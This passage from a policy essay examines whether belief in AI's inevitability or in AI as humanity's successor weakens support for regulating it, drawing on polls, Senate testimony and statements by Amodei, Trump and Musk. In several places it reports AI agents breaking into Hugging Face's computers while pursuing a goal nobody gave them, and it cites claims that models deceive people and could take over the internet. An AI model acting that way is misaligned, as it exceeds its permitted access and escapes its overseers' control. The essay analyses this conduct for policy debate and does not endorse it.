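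Of respondents who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group Bryson Gillette lists. But heavy regulation was still the most popular approach among them, so some must have supported both. The sample of 2,000 can't have included many AI workers, and nobody asked them about evolution or succession.

The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Participants read a description of the technology and the controversy about it before answering. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), stresses that only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible, while about half expected companies to build advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards.

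Newer polls from organisations that don't campaign on AI have found similar support for slowing down. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 47% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported safety standards even if they slowed development. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

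Support for refusing AI depends more on what the poll asks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In the same month, according to Common Dreams, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. The poll found 68% in favour, including majorities in both parties, and 25% against. Because the question combined the pause with the ban, the poll didn't measure support for the ban alone.

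These polls make it unlikely that talk of inevitability has destroyed public support for governing AI. They can't show whether support would be higher if people had never heard such talk.

### Doubts that rules would work

Many people want the government to control AI but doubt that it can. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 36% of Americans were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Confidence was already low in 2023, at 39%, and has hardly changed. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well.

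Distrust of government may reduce support for rules more than belief in inevitability does. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that Americans who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI and banning some of it, as were those who saw greater risks. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. These are correlations, and the analysis didn't include belief in inevitability. But telling people that no government can control AI might weaken the trust in government that is associated with support for restrictions.

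In focus groups, the same doubts didn't stop people from supporting particular rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes discussions held in July and August to find persuasive messages for AI safety. Whether or not they feared a catastrophe, participants supported six measures, including a way to switch AI off in a crisis and a requirement that companies report worrying incidents. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly.

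Some conservative men in focus groups doubted that American rules would restrain China, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. That is a sensible response to a race like the one in the two-rival example, where restraint benefits one side only if the other joins in. Focus groups are too small to represent a country, but these show that someone can think acting alone is futile and still want a treaty.

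In July, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to persuade conservatives in these groups that AI might cause a catastrophe. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, and participants took the danger much more seriously.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read that AI is humanity's evolutionary successor and then measured their support for governing it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments with 7,867 American adults, but the messages explained what AI is and how it can be biased. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) began by asking people how risky and predictable AI's effects are and whether AI needs regulation, but not whether anyone could stop it. A Cornell University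 trial with 1,500 participants, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, may come closer, but some of its registry information is private.

A good experiment would separate the three claims in the narrative. Everyone would read a short text about future AI, and the researchers would randomly vary three parts of it:

- whether it describes AI as the next stage of evolution
- whether it calls AI's takeover possible, very likely or certain
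- whether it adds that the takeover would be good

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions. Participants would then rate their support for slowing, steering and refusing AI separately. They would also rate how desirable a takeover would be and how well laws could work. Their answers would help distinguish four possible effects.

| Effect | What the experiment would find |
|---|---|
| Rationalisation | People who read that the takeover is certain like it more and support limits less |
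| Reactance | People who read that it is very likely support limits more than those who read that it is possible |
| Futility | People who read that it is certain dislike it as much as ever but have less faith in laws, especially a ban |
| Approval | People who read that it would be good support limits less, however certain it sounds |

The researchers would also have to ask participants afterward how certain they were, because many may think an outcome is only probable even after reading that it is certain.

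The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs roughly

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.8 / d)²

people, where p is the share who would support a limit anyway. If p is 64% and the effect is 3 percentage points, about the size of several effects that Battiston and colleagues found, n is about 4,000. Twelve groups of 1,000 would put 4,000 people in each of the three levels of certainty. With 250 people in each group, as in the Cornell trial's main groups, a simple comparison of two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points.

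Participants should also have a chance to act, such as by writing to a legislator, because people sign far fewer petitions than they say they will. Asking them again months later would show whether any effect lasted.

Even a perfect experiment on the public would leave out the people who hear the successor narrative most often and have the most influence over AI. Researchers could run smaller experiments with AI engineers and legislators' staff, but these would detect only a large effect. Few legislators would be likely to take part, so evidence about them has to come mainly from their statements and votes.

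## Inevitability and succession in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024, the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all 15 hours of testimony to find out what witnesses and senators took for granted. She sorted short passages into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three ideas, which senators also adopted: AI will bring enormous benefits, it is inevitable, and American companies serve the national interest by building it.

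### The genie and the gold rush

Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, said at the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, used the same image at the third. He pointed out that researchers had already published their algorithms and that anyone could easily send AI software across the world. That is true of existing software, but less true of future models, because training them requires chips like Nvidia's.

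Leach thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI assumed AI was inevitable, although Altman didn't say so. Altman told senators that his company could release its systems gradually, so that people had time to adjust, or build a very powerful one in secret and release it all at once. He didn't mention the option of not building it. But at the same hearing he asked for a federal agency to license the most powerful models, so he evidently thought the government could control how companies built them.

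Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, applied the idea of inevitability to a proposed pause in AI development. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said at the second hearing, in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter had asked for a six-month pause four months earlier, and two of the hearing's three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed it. Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers.

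Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. She is right about slowing AI but overstates his opposition to shaping it. His complaint that the gold rush had too few sheriffs suggests he wanted more oversight. Two months later, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing for advanced AI, and in 2025 they introduced a bill to make developers put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme.

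His remark about the pause is still worrying because it was partly a prediction about his own behaviour. As chair of a Senate subcommittee, he could draft a bill and ask colleagues to support it. If enough senators don't try because they expect the others not to, that expectation will prove correct.

Leach's study can't show whether the testimony changed anyone's mind. She gives representative passages, not a count of how often senators said AI was inevitable or disagreed, and she has no record of what the senators thought beforehand. Booker, for example, mentioned the genie four months before Dally did. Leach also says that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but elsewhere she counts 21 witnesses, which would reduce the industry share from nearly two-thirds to about half.

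None of the passages she quotes describes AI as the next stage of evolution. The closest is Russell's estimate that AI able to match humans would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, a value he called "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". But he was describing a financial incentive, and he had just asked for a pause.

Leach also noticed that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that strict rules could hold it back. These claims conflict less if the first is about AI worldwide and the second is about AI in America. Dally wanted the government to preserve the American lead. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, worried that China was developing AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia, warned against copying China's state-driven rules. These speakers thought somebody would inevitably build AI, and they wanted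 it to be Americans. A treaty that China kept would weaken their argument, but it would make no difference to someone who believed that AI was already destined to be humanity's evolutionary successor.

### National strategies and rival camps

Bareis and Katzenbach found similar language in four governments' AI strategies. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, the study also describes how such plans can lock a government in. Officials promise that AI will transform the economy, and they spend public money on it. They then need to earn a return and keep the promise, which gives them a reason to spend more. This resembles what Thomas Hughes called momentum, except that it can begin before there is much technology to protect.

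The strategies were written for investors and voters as well as officials, so they may exaggerate how certain their writers were. Governments also like to say they are preparing for something unavoidable because that makes the spending harder to oppose. All four documents predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2023 study by Onur Bakiner of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act. The respondents differed over whether law can or should direct technological change, and many disagreed with legislators about what AI's characteristics meant for regulation. The EU passed the act despite these disagreements.

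The three camps that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared disagree sharply about regulation. People who fear extinction want strong central control, accelerationists want hardly any regulation, and some scholars of AI's present harms doubt that reform can work, even though their field helped shape the AI Act. If all three camps are determinists, as Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude, determinism can't explain their disagreement.

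Marc Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of AI regulation, and his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) represents the accelerationists in their study. He uses evolutionary language, but about markets, which he calls an "exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system". He also writes that people will always be the masters of technology. He opposes slowing AI because he thinks growth solves human problems and delay would cause deaths.

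### Calls to slow down

In September 2025, some political leaders called for limits on AI. At the United Nations, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked for global rules on AI in weapons, and Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that humanity's fate could not be left to an algorithm. That same week, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. These would rule out particular uses and abilities, which doesn't require stopping AI as a whole.

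The calls in 2026 came from closer to the industry. In an open letter of 28 July titled "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers. AI company employees probably hear talk of inevitable superintelligence more often than almost anyone, yet these 1,100 still thought it worth asking for help to slow down. The letter doesn't show how colleagues who didn't sign felt. Some may have thought the request pointless, and others may have feared for their jobs.

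Some legislators went further. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. A few legislators can introduce a bill without expecting it to pass, so the bills are weak evidence of what either country will do. But they show that some elected politicians were now willing to sponsor a ban, three years after Blumenthal had dismissed a six-month pause.

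Four days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Altman, Musk and the heads of other large AI companies responded favourably, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

### What Amodei changed his mind about

Amodei's statements show how an inevitability claim can affect someone's policies, because he kept the claim while changing his policies. In an April 2025 essay, "The Urgency of Interpretability", he called the progress of AI inexorable but thought people could influence how it happened: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In January 2026, in "The Adolescence of Technology", he went further, calling even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and suggesting that its creation had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He argued that if democracies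 slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on.

By June, Amodei was worried that governments could not keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Either speeding up the institutions or slowing down the technology would narrow the gap.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which companies make AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet.

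He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, democratic countries would help their companies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other two need governments, partly because some agreements between competitors to slow down could be illegal.

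Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive people and attack computers, so researchers could learn from them, and he thought an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger. His argument is about what people could do with the time, so his new position doesn't require him to think AI is any less inevitable.

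In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. The second and third explain only why he thinks stopping would be undesirable. The first bears on feasibility only if those states would continue whatever anyone offered them, which negotiations with China are meant to test. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so he accepts that at least one company can refuse.

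The essay outlines a five-part law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to obey a speed limit meant to keep AI from taking over its own improvement completely, and slow the development of the most advanced models generally. Amodei thinks the danger depends on what developers and governments do, not on a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Chrysippus similarly thought a sick man's recovery might depend on calling a doctor.

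Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That matters because Amodei's objection to stopping depends partly on safety being achievable. If it isn't, the benefits he describes may never arrive.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had also announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. The delay was at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. So the competition argument still has force, because one company can slow itself down without slowing AI by much.

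Within eight months, Amodei went from treating slower development as hopeless to asking governments to enforce it. This is arguably not a reversal, since a delay of a year or two may not count as "substantially" slowing a technology. His belief that nobody can stop AI is now an argument only against trying to stop it, not against slowing it.

Some people suspect that Amodei has a commercial motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A company in the lead may benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Karpf doesn't accuse Amodei of insincerity, but he doesn't want AI companies to govern themselves. Unlike Amodei, he thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because laws change what companies can profit from. Both men want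 regulation, but they disagree about who should be in charge.

### The White House

President Donald Trump has often sounded as if he thinks AI is unstoppable. When he launched his AI plan in July 2025, he compared the industry to a beautiful baby and said, "We can't stop it," adding that people couldn't stop it with politics or foolish rules. He plainly meant that they shouldn't, because rules that couldn't stop AI would be useless but wouldn't threaten the industry. Politicians who say that nobody can stop AI may mean that it can't be stopped or that it shouldn't be, so it helps to check which.

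His remarks became less consistent in 2026. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay appeared, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

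His administration has nevertheless taken some steps to control AI. Amodei credits the White House with recommending, in an accord on superintelligence, something like his embedded evaluators for the whole industry, and with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents. Neither step forces a company to slow down. But the hotline makes sense only if both rivals think they share a danger, and that belief is one of the conditions that made it easier to restrict ozone-depleting chemicals.

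Nothing in these remarks suggests that Trump sees AI as humanity's heir. He considers the danger to humanity a hoax, so he presumably doesn't expect machines to replace humans. His main stated condition was about China, as it was for several of the senators and witnesses in Leach's study.

### Musk as a test case

Elon Musk does expect machines to overtake humanity, so he is a better test of whether the successor narrative makes a person give up on governing AI. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, summarizes an interview he gave to *The Economist* in July 2026. According to the summary, he predicted that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years, and doubted that humans would still be in control in ten. He considered AI's momentum unstoppable and thought people should reduce the risks while enjoying the progress. He recorded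 the interview a day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

Despite this apparent resignation, he proposed in the same interview that competing laboratories examine each other's most advanced models for a week or two before release. Rivals would have a reason to look hard for faults, and the government could use their findings to decide when to intervene. Companies that all wanted to release models quickly might be lenient with one another, but the plan would still briefly delay every release.

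Musk's bootloader post in October came three weeks after he supported Amodei's call to slow down. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he continued to talk about the dangers.

His interview with Walter Isaacson later that month shows what sort of governing he has in mind. In Huxiu's Chinese version, he says humans cannot workably insist on controlling everything once machines think far better than they do. He expects AI to treat people somewhat as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He would therefore train AI to seek the truth and be curious about the universe, hoping it will find human civilisation worth preserving. Musk also thinks that stories about AI affect the future, because AI may learn from them. He worries that if its training material is full of stories in which machines destroy humanity,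 AI may come to behave that way, so he wants technologists to offer more hopeful ones.

In December, he gave a practical reason for humans not to step aside. According to Huxiu's account of the interview, he said that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas people have shown that they can survive on Earth, so they should remain as a final safeguard. He also liked an idea he had heard years earlier at a conference in Puerto Rico, that AI should aim to give humanity as much freedom of action as possible.

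Musk continued to support some limits even as he grew more cheerful about succession, which is evidence that not everyone who accepts the successor narrative will oppose all governance. The narrative may have affected which limits he supports. He thinks humans will lose control within ten years, so he has little reason to favor a plan that depends on their keeping it, and his own proposals are brief reviews and better values for AI.

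But the reason he gave Isaacson for working on AI was the race, not evolution. In March 2023 he both signed the letter asking for a six-month pause and registered the company that became xAI. Someone with no interest in humanity's successor could have done both for the same reason, since a pause would help a late entrant catch up. His approval of a slowdown also hardly constrains him until a government enforces one. His case shows that a person can hold these beliefs together, but not how many people do, or what he would do if a law threatened his company.

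### Why people oppose regulation

Rivalry with China, profit, distrust of regulators and the belief that AI is humanity's successor could each explain much of the opposition to AI regulation. Asking what would lead an opponent to accept regulation makes these motives easier to tell apart.

| Main reason for opposing limits | What should change the opponent's mind | Examples from the debate |
|---|---|---|
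| Rivalry with China | A limit that also binds China | Trump accepts guardrails that don't leave America far behind |
| Profit | A limit that costs the company little or hurts its competitors more | IBM asked senators to regulate particular uses, not the technology itself |
| Distrust of regulators | A rule that officials and large companies can't easily abuse | Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" |
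| Belief in succession | Very little, if the limit keeps humans in charge | Larry Page reportedly thought restraining digital minds would be wrong |

The first three reasons come up constantly in public. When Republicans tried in 2025 to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, Senator Ted Cruz, the plan's leading advocate, argued that a mass of state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Opponents of regulation seem to fight it because they believe it works, since people don't go to this much trouble over laws they think can have no effect.

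Financial motives are harder to separate from the other reasons, because someone with a financial interest can also sincerely worry about China. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political campaign group that started with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws, and says that a patchwork of state rules would cause America to lose jobs and its lead over China. Its backers have a financial reason to support that argument whether or not it is true. But Amodei and Altman also run companies with a great deal to gain from AI, and both asked for a slowdown. Financial interest therefore doesn't always lead to opposition to regulation, though it might still explain their position if companies prefer rules they can live with.

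Axios reported that Sacks raised a different objection, regulatory capture, in which companies use the rules meant to control them for their own benefit. Karpf similarly distrusts industry self-regulation, but he concludes that governments should regulate the industry more independently. Distrust of the companies can therefore lead to more regulation as well as less.

The race also explains much of what happens inside the companies. In the Hoover Institution's EconTalk episode *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), Isaacson says that people who fear AI could doom everyone keep building it because they feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it applies equally to people who would hate to see AI take humanity's place.

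Belief in succession has hardly any place in these debates, and nearly all the public opposition to regulation would remain without it. Cruz would still worry about China, investors would still want a return, and Sacks would still distrust the large laboratories. Inevitability matters more, mostly as a prediction about competitors. Without the rivalry with China, the senators and witnesses who called AI unstoppable would lose one of their main reasons for saying so.

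Some officials and executives may hold successionist views that they don't mention in public. Telling a Senate hearing that machines should replace people would be unlikely to win support, so silence there doesn't prove that nobody believes it. The views of a few people matter more in a company, where a founder can decide what to build without asking a committee. Sutton's and Page's statements show that some influential people hold such beliefs, but not that those beliefs changed a law.

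The clearest effect of successionism that anyone has described is on the race to develop AI. Musk says his quarrel with Page led him to help found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had most of the leading researchers and computing power. If his account is right, Page's successionism helped bring about a second powerful laboratory by alarming Musk. OpenAI's backers had founded it to keep AI safe, but it also gave Google a competitor.
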